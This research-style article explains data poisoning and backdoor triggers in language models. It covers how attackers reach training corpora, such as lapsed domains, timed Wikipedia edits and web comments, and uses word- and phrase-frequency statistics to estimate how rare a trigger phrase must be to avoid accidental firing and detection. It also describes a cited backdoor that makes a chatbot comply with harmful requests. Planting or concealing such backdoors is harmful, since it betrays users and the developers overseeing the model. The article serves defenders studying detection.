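# Phrase rarity in natural text: what it means for hidden backdoor triggers and for detecting them

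## Backdoors, triggers and why rare phrases are used

A large language model learns to produce text by adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts well the words in a very large collection of documents called the training corpus. Much of that corpus comes from the public web, and no one could read all of it. Someone who gets documents into the corpus can therefore influence what the model learns, which researchers call data poisoning. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger is often a word or short phrase that people almost never write. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *backdoor poisoning attack* more broadly, because it covers inputs that follow "a particular backdoor pattern", which need not be a phrase.

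Suppose a prankster wants future chatbots to answer in rhyming verse whenever someone types "marmalade tugboat". That phrase is the trigger. The rhyming answer is the payload, meaning the output or action that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The prankster publishes some web pages in which the phrase appears together with verse, and each of those pages is a poisoned document. Later, a company collects them along with billions of other pages and trains a model on them all. The training procedure treats the prankster's pages like any others. The model learns to predict what comes next in the text, and because verse always followed "marmalade tugboat", it learns to produce verse after that phrase.

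Asked how long to boil an egg, the backdoored chatbot gives a sensible answer in prose. If the same question starts with "marmalade tugboat", it writes a poem about eggs. A tester who does not know the phrase could ask ten thousand ordinary questions and notice nothing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason. Guessing the phrase is hopeless too. The small model used in the main experiments of Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows nearly six billion billion different four-token strings.

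The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the payload. If the tester puts "marmalade tugboat" into 200 questions and gets 188 poems, the rate is 94%. A model that always answered in verse would score 100%, so researchers also test the model without the trigger, where it should do as well as an unpoisoned one. Souly and colleagues also measure what they call near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger. In the example, the tester would type "marmalade steamboat" and count how often the chatbot answers in prose.

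### Who can put text into a training corpus

Training usually runs in stages, and different people can reach the data at each stage. In pretraining, the model learns from raw text, most of it from the web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online might supply training data.

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could gain that ability. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the content afresh, and some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have let them lapse. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image-and-caption datasets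 by buying $60 worth of lapsed domains. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a bad edit to be copied before it is reverted. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six of the datasets now have integrity checks.

Wikipedia, though, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, while Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplies nearly all the rest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether a stranger could get text into a corpus through the comment sections of other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived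 the conversion of web pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters that corpus builders use to remove junk. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share. This is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because it assumes a successful comment on every page that has a comment section. Graf and colleagues ran no live attack, to avoid harming anyone's site. They also examined advertisements and found that these would not work, because their text never reaches the crawler's plain-text copy.

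Text written to interfere with AI training has already reached pretraining data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that people run against AI crawlers. Two of them trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third serves text and code with deliberate mistakes. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from these tools, but only one, a page from a maze, was found in FineWeb, a released pretraining corpus. These documents were not backdoors. More worryingly, 93.6% of the code from the mistake-serving tool passed a public filtering pipeline, against 95.0% of ordinary source code, even though 66.5% of the tool's code samples had defects such as invented facts or broken logic. The filters mostly check a document's form rather than its content, so a defender cannot rely on them to remove a poisoned document that looks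 normal.

Older attacks were easier to carry out. NIST's (2025) report on attacks against machine learning lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from whatever users sent them, so the attackers didn't need to break into a corpus.

After pretraining comes fine-tuning, which uses far less text and attaches an answer to each item. Labelled data pairs a text with a category, such as a film review with the mark "positive". Instruction data pairs a request with a good reply. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), developers assemble instruction data from existing datasets, model-generated text and handwritten examples, and the human-annotated and open-source portions are especially open to poisoning. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts over 100,000 public datasets, according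 to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Companies also buy data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. It is less clear how feasible that would be, and Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied it less than poisoning through the web. Yet tampering with fine-tuning data is the most common assumption in the literature on fine-tuning attacks, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*.

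How a defender can search for triggers depends on whether the texts are labeled. When every text has a label, the defender can count how often each phrase appears with each label, and a phrase that always appears with the same one is worth inspecting. Raw web text has no labels, so the defender has to check whether a phrase appears alongside some other kind of text more often than chance predicts. A score for this is called an association measure.

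Counting phrases in the training corpus doesn't help against attackers who leave the corpus alone. They can tamper with the training procedure or the finished weights instead, then offer the model for download. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and the person who downloads the model has no poisoned documents to examine.

### Counting words and phrases

The sentence "the tugboat passed the lighthouse and the tugboat stopped" illustrates some basic terms in text statistics. It has nine words, but only six different ones. Each distinct word is a type, and each appearance of it is an occurrence. (Many textbooks and lecture notes, including the University of Texas at Austin's *Statistical Natural Language Processing*, use "token" for an occurrence, but that term can be confused with the word pieces that a language model reads.) Here "the" occurs three times, "tugboat" twice, and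 the other four types once each. A type that occurs exactly once in a corpus is a hapax, from the Greek for "said once". The frequency spectrum records how many types occur once, twice, three times and so on, which for this sentence is four, one and one.

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and the same terms apply to it. The nine-word sentence contains eight two-word sequences, seven of them distinct. "The tugboat" appears twice, and the other six are hapaxes. All seven three-word sequences are hapaxes. The longer sequences are already rarer than the shorter ones in this sentence, and the same thing happens in a corpus of billions of documents, on a scale that matters a great deal for triggers.

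Document frequency is the number of documents that contain a type, regardless of how often each one repeats it. If the tugboat sentence is one document in a corpus of three, and one of the other two also mentions a tugboat, then "tugboat" has a document frequency of two, or two thirds as a share. A made-up name that appears 300 times in one novel and a slogan that appears once on each of 300 unrelated pages have the same number of occurrences, but their document frequencies are 1 and 300.

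### Two kinds of stealth

Attackers want a backdoor to stay hidden, but researchers have used "stealth" loosely. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors use it for poisoned data that is hard to detect and others for attacks that alter only a small fraction of the data. When the trigger is a phrase, the two most important requirements are hard to satisfy together: the trigger must not fire by accident in ordinary use, and the poisoned documents must not stand out in the corpus.

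A backdoor fires accidentally when ordinary text happens to contain the trigger or something close to it, and this exposes the backdoor to the model's users. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, showed how easily this can happen when the trigger is made of everyday words. They used a backdoored classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its trigger, borrowed from earlier work, was a bland sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They inserted parts of that sentence into reviews and counted how often the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted.

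| Text inserted into the review | Backdoored classifier | Clean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| Only the part about watching it with friends | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| Only the part about watching it last weekend | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| Only the part about a nearby cinema | 39.6% | 5.8% |

The clean classifier's column is its ordinary error rate. Two of the three fragments worked almost as well as the full trigger, and both occur in real film reviews.

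Yang and colleagues inserted the fragment into every test review, so their percentages measure how often the backdoor fires when the fragment is present. The rate of accidental firing in real use is that percentage multiplied by the share of ordinary inputs that contain the fragment. If a fragment that fires 93% of the time appeared in one review in a thousand (an invented frequency), the backdoor would go off about 930 times in a million reviews, and somebody would surely complain. Rare phrases are attractive mainly because they avoid these accidental firings. A phrase that people type once in a billion inputs would most likely not fire at all over the same million.

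Rare strings were used as triggers in early work on language models. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in downloadable weights using the strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". Each string occurred fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books, which made it rare but far from a hapax. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) still uses "tq", "mn" and "cf" as example triggers.

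Kurita and colleagues avoided common words as triggers because they could set off the backdoor by accident and because later fine-tuning would probably overwrite it. A word like "the" occurs throughout the clean data, and each occurrence trains the model to behave normally.

But rarity also makes a trigger easy to spot for anyone who checks. Yang and colleagues put "cf" into film reviews, deleted the words of each review one at a time, and measured the perplexity of the remaining text, a score that rises when a language model rates a text as less probable. Deleting "cf" always gave a score in the lowest tenth for that review. For a simple language model based on two-word sequences, they also proved an upper limit on the perplexity after a deletion. The limit is lower when the deleted word is rarer and when its two neighbours are more likely to appear side by side, so a rare word inserted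 into a common expression is about the easiest kind of trigger to detect.

That test examines one input at a time, as it reaches the model. In a training corpus, a defender can also look for repetition. A single page is very unlikely to teach a model a reliable backdoor, though a few hundred can be enough (250 documents sufficed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments). So the prankster has to repeat the rare phrase in the poisoned data. If nobody else ever writes "marmalade tugboat", the phrase goes from no occurrences in the corpus to a few hundred, all in poisoned documents and next to verse. A few hundred extra occurrences of a common phrase would be hard to notice among the ordinary ones, but the phrase's link to the payload would be much weaker, and ordinary users would keep setting off the backdoor.

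Li and colleagues list triggers that are not fixed phrases, such as long templates, themes and cues that carry over from one language to another, and they think triggers are better regarded as conditional patterns than as single strings. A fixed, rare phrase is probably the easiest kind of trigger to find by counting. A defender who holds the corpus needs to know how many phrases are rare enough to serve as triggers, because if there were only a few thousand, the defender could try them all on the model. The defender also needs to know whether teaching a model such a phrase leaves a pattern in the corpus that counting could reveal. Any test for that pattern will also flag innocent phrases or documents, and the web has plenty of product names, slogans and scraps of boilerplate that occur on a few hundred pages and nowhere else.

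## How often phrases recur in natural text

A small number of words make up much of any long text, and most of the distinct words in it are rare. Kornai found in *Zipf's law outside the middle range* that fewer than 200 words make up almost half of the text in an American newspaper. Phrase frequencies are even more uneven. Linguists have known for about a century that word frequencies fall off in a regular pattern, which gives a first estimate of how many distinct words in a corpus occur once, ten times or a few hundred times.

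### Zipf's law

Take a large text, count how often each word occurs, and rank the words from the most frequent to the least. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second word on the list occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. If f(r) is the number of occurrences of the word at rank r, and C is a constant for the text, then

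f(r) = C / r

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf popularised the law in the 1930s and 1940s, though Dębowski (2023), in *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models*, credits J. B. Estoup with noticing it in French by 1916. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the law but haven't settled on one. In one of them, hitting typewriter keys at random produces much the same pattern, so a text can fit the law well without meaning anything.

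The Brown corpus, a million words of American English, shows how closely word frequencies follow Zipf's law. According to Baroni and Evert's *Word Frequency Distributions with the zipfR package*, "the" occurs 69,836 times and "of", the second most common word, occurs 36,365 times, a little over half as often. The third, "and", occurs 28,826 times, while the law predicts 23,279. At rank 8,000 the law predicts about nine occurrences, and the words around that rank, such as "polynomials" and "bleak", occur ten times each.

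On a graph with logarithmic axes, Zipf's law is a straight line with a slope of −1. Real texts often have a slightly different slope, so researchers add an exponent, a, and write f(r) = C / r^a. With a smaller exponent, the line is flatter and frequency falls more slowly from rank to rank.

### From ranks to the frequency spectrum

Rare phrases are at the bottom of the list, and the law predicts how many types are there. If the text has V types, the last one, at rank V, occurs once, so C / V = 1 and C = V. The type at rank r therefore occurs V / r times, which is at least m when r is no larger than V / m. This means that a share of 1/m of the types occur at least m times. Half occur at least twice, a third at least three times, and one in 250 at least 250 times.

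To find the share that occurs exactly m times, subtract the share that occurs at least m + 1 times from the share that occurs at least m times:

1/m − 1/(m + 1) = 1/(m(m + 1))

Half of all types therefore occur only once (these are called hapaxes), a sixth occur twice, and a twelfth occur three times.

The same steps work for any exponent a. C is now V^a, and a type occurs at least m times when its rank is no larger than V × m^(−1/a), so the share of such types is m^(−1/a). Hapaxes, the types that occur only once, therefore make up 1 − 2^(−1/a) of all types. A flatter curve has a larger proportion of rare types. With an exponent of 0.5, three quarters of the types are hapaxes, compared with half for an exponent of 1.

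Baroni and Evert's table for the Brown corpus lists which ranks share each low frequency, so it is possible to check the formula with exponent 1 against real counts:

| Occurrences (m) | Exactly m, Zipf's law | Exactly m, Brown corpus | At least m, Zipf's law | At least m, Brown corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 42.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.0% | 33.3% | 43.4% |
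| 5 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 20.0% | 30.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 18.3% |

The formula has roughly the right shape, but it predicts too many hapaxes (words that occur only once) and underestimates the share of words that occur ten times or more by nearly half.

### What the hapaxes are

Hapaxes also make up about half the vocabulary of other texts. In *An Asymptotic Model for the English Hapax/Vocabulary Ratio*, Fan (2010) collected earlier measurements showing that they account for 44% of the vocabulary in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 49.8% in *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and 56.6% in 43 million words of the newspaper that Kornai studied. Fan found this odd because rare words should turn up a second time as a corpus grows, reducing the share of hapaxes.

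In the British National Corpus, which has 100 million words, the share does shrink at first. Fan mixed blocks of text in random order and watched the hapax share fall from 45.8% to a low of 39.0% at about 3.8 million words. Then it rose again, reaching 44.6% for the whole corpus. (Fan counted different forms of one word, such as "boil" and "boiled", as the same type.)

To find out why, Fan looked at 1,000 of the 154,403 hapaxes. Only 232 were dictionary words. Another 416 were names of people, places, organisations and brands, 161 were strings of letters and digits, 123 were numbers and 50 were typing errors. The rest were foreign words and interjections. As a corpus grows, ordinary words get repeated, but new names, codes and misprints keep appearing. A large corpus therefore contains many harmless rare strings, so a short nonsense string like the "tq" that Kurita and colleagues used as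 a trigger is not suspicious just because it is rare.

Fan also thought that the hapax share would approach 100% in an unlimited corpus, and supported this with a simulation that drew words at random from *Through the Looking-Glass* and added six random strings to every 94 words. After 64 million words, 99.9% of the types were hapaxes. This result depends heavily on the design, because the random strings almost never repeat and were about forty times as dense as comparable strings in the British National Corpus. On the web, people copy pages, so even a random string may occur many times.

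### Where the law fails

Kornai found that the law works best in the middle of the list. The words at the top, such as "the" and "of", depend mostly on grammar for their use, and their frequencies follow no simple curve. Even their order is unstable. When Kornai enlarged the newspaper sample from 10 million to 20 million words, the top four changed from "the, of, a, to" to "the, of, to, a".

Zipf's law also fails at the low-frequency end, and this failure matters more for rare phrases. In corpora of a million words or more, word frequencies drop below Zipf's line from about rank 5,000, according to Le, Sicilia-Garcia and colleagues (2002), in *Extension of Zipf's Law to Words and Phrases*. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) describes this drop as a second power law with a larger exponent, which is typical of very large collections of texts. *Zipf's law in 50 languages*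 (2018) reports deviations in all 50 languages tested, with the curve always breaking into three segments. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, put the law's useful range for single words at three to four orders of magnitude. Zipf's law is still a very good approximation for many corpora, as *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) points out, but it is a poor basis for counting rare types exactly.

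Zipf's law fits better when phrases are counted along with single words. Le and colleagues ranked single words and sequences of up to five words together by frequency. In both English and Mandarin, the combined curve on log-log axes was close to a straight line with slope −1 beyond rank 100. Williams and colleagues cut text at random into phrases of mixed length and found that the law held over as many as nine orders of magnitude in rank.

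Dębowski explains why the exact law cannot hold for texts of every size. If it did, the most frequent word would make up about 1/(ln V + 0.15) of a text with V distinct words, so its share would shrink as the vocabulary grew. But "the" takes up about the same share of a long text as of a short one. If that share is a tenth, the law fits only a text with about 18,900 distinct words, which corresponds to a length of about 84,000 words, somewhat less than an average novel. Shorter and longer texts have to deviate from the law, including training corpora, which are millions of times longer.

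### How fast new types appear

Under Heaps's law, the number of types V in a text grows with the number of occurrences N as V = K × N^β, where K and β are constants and β is less than 1. Kornai measured a β of about 0.75 in the newspaper, so doubling the corpus multiplied its vocabulary by about 1.7. In James Joyce's *Ulysses*, β was closer to 0.9. Kornai also showed that when Zipf's law holds with an exponent a above 1, the vocabulary must follow Heaps's law with β = 1/a.

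A related result, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next item in a text will be new. If we remove one word from the corpus at random, its type disappears only if the word was a hapax. The chance of this is V₁ / N, where V₁ is the number of hapaxes. The next word in the text is in much the same position as the removed word, so the chance that it is new is also about V₁ / N. For the Brown corpus this is 19,130 divided by a million, or about one word in 52. For the British National Corpus, using Fan's counting method, it is about one in 650.

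The estimate assumes that the next text comes from the same source as the corpus, and it is too low when the corpus contains copies. If every document appeared twice, the corpus would have no hapaxes and the estimate would be zero, even though the next document would contain something new.

Since V₁ / N is the chance that the next word adds a type, it is also the rate at which the vocabulary grows. Dębowski used this to test Heaps's law. Under that law, the growth rate is β × V / N. Setting this equal to V₁ / N gives V₁ / V = β, so the hapax share, V₁ / V, should equal β at every text length. The newspaper does not fit this prediction, since its β is 0.75 but its hapax share is 56.6%.

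Dębowski therefore modelled the hapax share as a function of text length and derived the rest of the frequency spectrum from it. In 14 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library, the share fell by roughly 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. An S-shaped (logistic) curve fitted best, with an average misfit to vocabulary growth of about 9, compared with 832 for the constant share that Heaps's law implies. This curve doesn't carry over to the web, because the share rises again in large corpora, as Fan found. Dębowski suggests treating such a corpus as a mixture of ordinary vocabulary, which slowly runs out, and rare strings, which keep appearing.

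### Why longer phrases are rarer

A text has almost as many five-word sequences as words, since one starts at nearly every word, but far more of the sequences are distinct. The occurrences of "the" are divided among "the tugboat", "the lighthouse" and every other pair that starts with "the", and the occurrences of each pair are divided again when a third word is added. A sequence can never be more frequent than its rarest word. As n-grams get longer, the most frequent ones therefore occur less often and the ranked list gets much longer, and both changes make the curve flatter.

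Le and colleagues measured Zipf exponents in *Wall Street Journal* text of 0.65 to 0.67 for two-word sequences and 0.34 to 0.42 for five-word sequences, depending on the year. Under the formula 1 − 2^(−1/a), where a is the exponent, 81% of distinct sequences would occur only once at an exponent of 0.42.

Silva and Cunha (2021), in *A Model for Predicting n-gram Frequency Distribution in Large Corpora*, used much more text, including a sample of 1.1 billion words from the English Wikipedia. Their exponents for that sample also fall with length, from 1.16 for single words to 0.80 for six-word sequences. They fitted their formula to the observed number of sequences that occur only once. The shares in the last column are calculated from that formula and their published values.

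| Length of sequence | Share of text taken by the most frequent one | Hapaxes, as a share of types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6.7% | 69% |
| 2 words | 3.3% | 75% |
| 3 words | 0.63% | 81% |
| 4 words | 0.23% | 87% |
| 5 words | 0.18% | 90% |
| 6 words | 0.14% | 92% |

The simpler formula, with Silva and Cunha's exponent of 0.81 for five-word sequences, would give only 57%. It ties the number of distinct sequences to the frequency of the most common one, whereas their formula sets the two separately. An exponent alone is thus a poor guide to how many sequences occur only once, and exponents from different papers are hard to compare. Still, in a billion words, about nine in ten distinct five-word sequences occur only once.

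### Counts from the web

Two groups have published counts on a scale closer to that of a training corpus, and Google was first. Brants and Franz (2006), in *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1*, report 1,024,908,267,229 words of English web text and 1,176,470,663 distinct five-word sequences that occur at least 40 times. Franz and Brants (2006), in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, give this cutoff and say they also discarded words with fewer than 200 occurrences. The collection therefore has no data on hapaxes, but it does show that many odd phrases reach the 40-occurrence cutoff in a trillion words. For example, "serve as the insourced" occurs 67 times, and the misspelled "serve as the indispensible" occurs 40 times.

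Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014), in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, counted every n-gram (sequence of one to five words) in Common Crawl's English text, including those that occur only once. They first removed repeated lines, such as "Add to", which occurred 1.37 billion times. This cut the text by about 80%, leaving 975 billion words and punctuation marks. The remaining text contained just over 500 billion distinct n-grams, of which 264 billion were five words long, so a distinct five-word sequence occurred fewer than four times on average.

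The two collections are about the same size, so dividing one set of counts by the other shows roughly what share of types reach Google's cutoffs.

| Length | Distinct types, Buck and colleagues | Types above the cutoff, Brants and Franz | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 2.64 billion | 13.6 million (at least 200) | 0.51% |
| 2 words | 15.3 billion | 315 million (at least 40) | 2.1% |
| 3 words | 61.9 billion | 977 million (at least 40) | 1.6% |
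| 4 words | 156.8 billion | 1.31 billion (at least 40) | 0.84% |
| 5 words | 263.7 billion | 1.18 billion (at least 40) | 0.45% |

Zipf's law with exponent 1 predicts that 1/200 of types, or 0.5%, occur at least 200 times, which almost exactly matches the ratio for single words. It predicts that 2.5% occur at least 40 times. The ratio for two-word sequences is fairly close to this, but the ratio for five-word sequences is less than a fifth of it, as expected from a flatter curve. An exponent of about 0.68 would reproduce the five-word ratio.

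These ratios are rough. Google did not remove duplicates, so boilerplate pushed some sequences over the cutoff, and the two groups split text into words differently. The good agreement for single words could be partly luck. But even if the five-word ratio were off by a factor of five, fewer than 3% of distinct five-word sequences would occur 40 times or more in a trillion words.

### How much of a new text has occurred before

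The inventories describe phrases already in a corpus, but whether a trigger fires by accident depends on what people write afterwards. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured how much of that later writing is new. They compared texts with the Pile, an open training corpus of 334 billion tokens, using an index that can find matches of any length. They counted tokens rather than words, and ten tokens usually make fewer than ten words.

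Merrill and colleagues took 500 human-written Reddit and scientific documents that postdate the Pile's collection and cut each to its first 1,000 tokens. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were absent from the Pile, compared with 98% of the ten-token sequences. At each position in a document, they also measured the longest sequence ending there that occurred in the Pile. These sequences averaged 4.74 tokens, and the longest was 66.

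This directly measures the quantity that Good-Turing estimates, except that the new text comes from only two of the many kinds of source in the Pile. Most short sequences that people write already appear in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens, but most sequences longer than a sentence fragment do not. Text from Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, repeated the corpus slightly more often, with 93% of its ten-token sequences new.

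Merrill and colleagues also examined 500 human-written documents from the Pile's validation set, which its builders held back from training so that others could test models on unseen text. The longest match with the training data averaged 29.94 tokens per document, more than six times the figure for the later text. A quarter of the documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, and 13.6% shared a sequence of 100.

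People rarely write the same 50 tokens independently. Merrill and colleagues estimated how long a chance match could plausibly be, assuming that nine in ten tokens are at least as hard to predict as a choice among three or four equally likely options. Under that assumption, beyond a length of about 23 tokens there are more possible sequences than positions in the Pile, so nearly every longer sequence in independently written text should be new.

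The long matches come from duplicated documents. The same document can appear on the web many times, and the researchers used a version of the Pile with its duplicates left in, so one copy could be in the training data and another in the validation set. 2.4% of the validation documents matched a stretch of the training data from beginning to end. In such a document, the longest match is one token at the first position, two at the second, and so on up to 1,000, for an average of about 500. These documents alone add about 12 tokens to the overall average. A defender who used held-out text like this to estimate how often a long phrase recurs would mostly be measuring duplication.

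Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) have since made similar measurements in *Beyond Memorization* against two corpora, the Pile and Dolma (about three trillion tokens). As a baseline for judging language models, they checked the reference answers in existing datasets. One dataset asks for creative ways to solve a practical problem with everyday objects, and another asks for single lines of poetry.

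| Reference text | Corpus | New 4-grams | New 5-grams | New 6-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical solutions | The Pile | 48.2% | 74.8% | 90.5% |
| Practical solutions | Dolma | 35.9% | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Lines of poetry | The Pile | 32.1% | 51.1% | 52.0% |
| Lines of poetry | Dolma | 18.8% | 35.8% | 46.2% |

Dolma is about nine times as large as the Pile, yet four fifths of the six-item sequences in the practical solutions did not appear in it. Adding one or two items to a sequence changed this share more than switching corpora did. The poetry was less original by this measure, possibly because the web holds many copies of well-known poems. How often a phrase of a given length recurs depends on the kind of text as well as the size of the corpus, and a phrase that is rare in one setting may be fairly common in another.

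## How many phrases are rare enough to serve as triggers

If any word can fill any position, a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, 1.25 × 10^14 (125 trillion) three-word phrases and 6.25 × 10^18 four-word phrases. Most of them are nonsense, such as "of whereas tugboat", and a defender who expects the trigger to read like English can ignore those. But a trigger can also contain names, codes and misprints, and a list of 50,000 words leaves out most of the ones on the web.

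### Counting plausible phrases

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next word in a text, and we can use it to estimate roughly how many phrases people would plausibly write. If the entropy is H bits per word, the next word is about as uncertain as a choice among 2^H equally likely words. There are then about 2^(nH) plausible phrases of n words, each with a probability of about 2^(−nH). Information theorists call these typical sequences, and nearly all long stretches of real text are among them.

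The result depends heavily on H. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) gives averages across several languages of 5.3 bits per word in normal order and 8.9 bits after the words are shuffled, from Montemurro and Zanette's study of 7,077 texts. Shuffling destroys the grammar but keeps the word frequencies, so word order accounts for the 3.6-bit difference. English is close to the average, at around 9 bits when shuffled, according to *Complexity and universality in the long-range order of words* (2015). The last two columns below are estimates calculated from these averages.

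| Words in the phrase | All combinations of 50,000 words | Typical phrases, shuffled text (8.9 bits) | Typical phrases, normal order (5.3 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 480 | 39 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 230,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 110 million | 61,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 95 million |
| 8 | 3.9 × 10^37 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 5.8 × 10^12 |

Each extra word multiplies the number of combinations by 50,000, but it multiplies the number of typical phrases in normal order by only 39.

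For short phrases, the last column is far too low. Buck and colleagues counted 61.9 billion distinct three-word sequences, about a million times the estimate of 61,000. One reason is that the estimate uses 5.3 bits for every word, a figure that applies to words with plenty of text before them, and the first word of a phrase has none. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that web text keeps getting easier to predict as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. The more important reason is that the formula counts only typical phrases, the ones people write often. "Marmalade tugboat" is grammatical, but it would not be among the 1,600 typical two-word phrases. The formula therefore gives a rough minimum for the number of plausible phrases and leaves out the rare ones that could serve as triggers.

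Even the minimum is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (Han, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) estimated 3.46 bits of entropy per word when the previous three words are known, using a corpus of 740 million words. That value reduces the number of typical eight-word phrases from 5.8 trillion to about 215 million. The same method gave only 1.50 bits on a corpus of 1.2 million words, probably because such a small sample contains few of the possible continuations. Entropy also varies with the type of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured about 3.7 bits per token in stories from Reddit, less in children's stories and more in poetry.

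### How often a phrase would fire by accident

A phrase's natural rate, q, is the share of positions in ordinary text at which it starts. In a service that processes T tokens a day, the phrase appears qT times a day on average. If T is 100 billion (an invented figure), a phrase with a rate of one in a million appears 100,000 times a day, and one with a rate of one in a billion appears 100 times. At one in ten trillion, it appears about once every 100 days. The number of accidental firings is the number of appearances multiplied by the share that set off the backdoor.

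Even unusual words appear often at this scale. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in three collections of chatbot conversations. In one of them, WildChat, "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) occurred in 42 of every million rounds of conversation. At that rate, the word would appear in about 420 rounds a day on a service that handles ten million (again an invented figure).

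How many accidental activations an attacker can tolerate depends on the payload. Zhang, Guan and colleagues used "dormant" as their trigger, which occurred in about 1,900 of every million WildChat rounds. Their backdoor makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request, but only if the chatbot's own earlier reply contained the word, so most ordinary appearances of "dormant" would have no visible effect. Users would notice at once if the trigger instead made the chatbot write a poem about eggs.

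If the attacker accepts one accidental appearance a month in the service that reads 100 billion tokens a day, the trigger's natural rate can be at most one in three trillion. This ceiling excludes few phrases. One three-word sequence starts at each position in a text (ignoring the last two words), so the rates of all three-word sequences add up to one. At most three trillion of them can therefore be above the ceiling, which is 2.4% of the 125 trillion possible combinations. The same limit of three trillion applies to phrases of any other length, and for four-word phrases it is less than one in a million of the possible combinations.

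The ceiling excludes a much larger share of short triggers. It rules out nearly all established single words, because even a word that just met Google's cutoff of 200 occurrences in a trillion would appear about 20 times a day in this service. For two-word phrases, the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that any would pass, since there are only 2.5 billion combinations and the ceiling could in principle exclude them all. Many pairs of unrelated rare words would probably pass anyway.

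### Why absence from a corpus proves little

A defender might check a phrase's natural rate by searching a large corpus for it. If the rate is q and occurrences are independent, the chance of finding none in N tokens is about e^(−qN), which is 5% when qN is 3. At the 95% confidence level, a phrase that is absent from a trillion tokens could therefore still have a rate as high as three in a trillion, which would be about two appearances a week in the example service. To confirm that a phrase meets the ceiling of one appearance a month, the defender would need about nine trillion tokens with no occurrences.

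The corpus would also have to resemble what users write. "Petrichor" was absent from ChatAlpaca, the smallest of the three collections, but present in the other two. Chance alone could explain its absence, since at the WildChat rate about one in eight samples of 50,000 rounds would lack the word.

Longer phrases are usually missing from a corpus, even when people write them. Nearly all the ten-token sequences that Merrill and colleagues took from new human writing were missing from their corpus. The Good-Turing estimate gives the combined probability of all unseen phrases, but it doesn't predict which of them will appear next.

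### Similar phrases

A backdoor may also fire on phrases that resemble its trigger, and the ceiling then applies to all of them combined. *TokenScanner* (2026) examined backdoors in small add-ons for image-generating models. Most fragments of the trigger set off the backdoor, as did most tokens that the model represents similarly to the trigger. These tokens are often close to the trigger in meaning or spelling.

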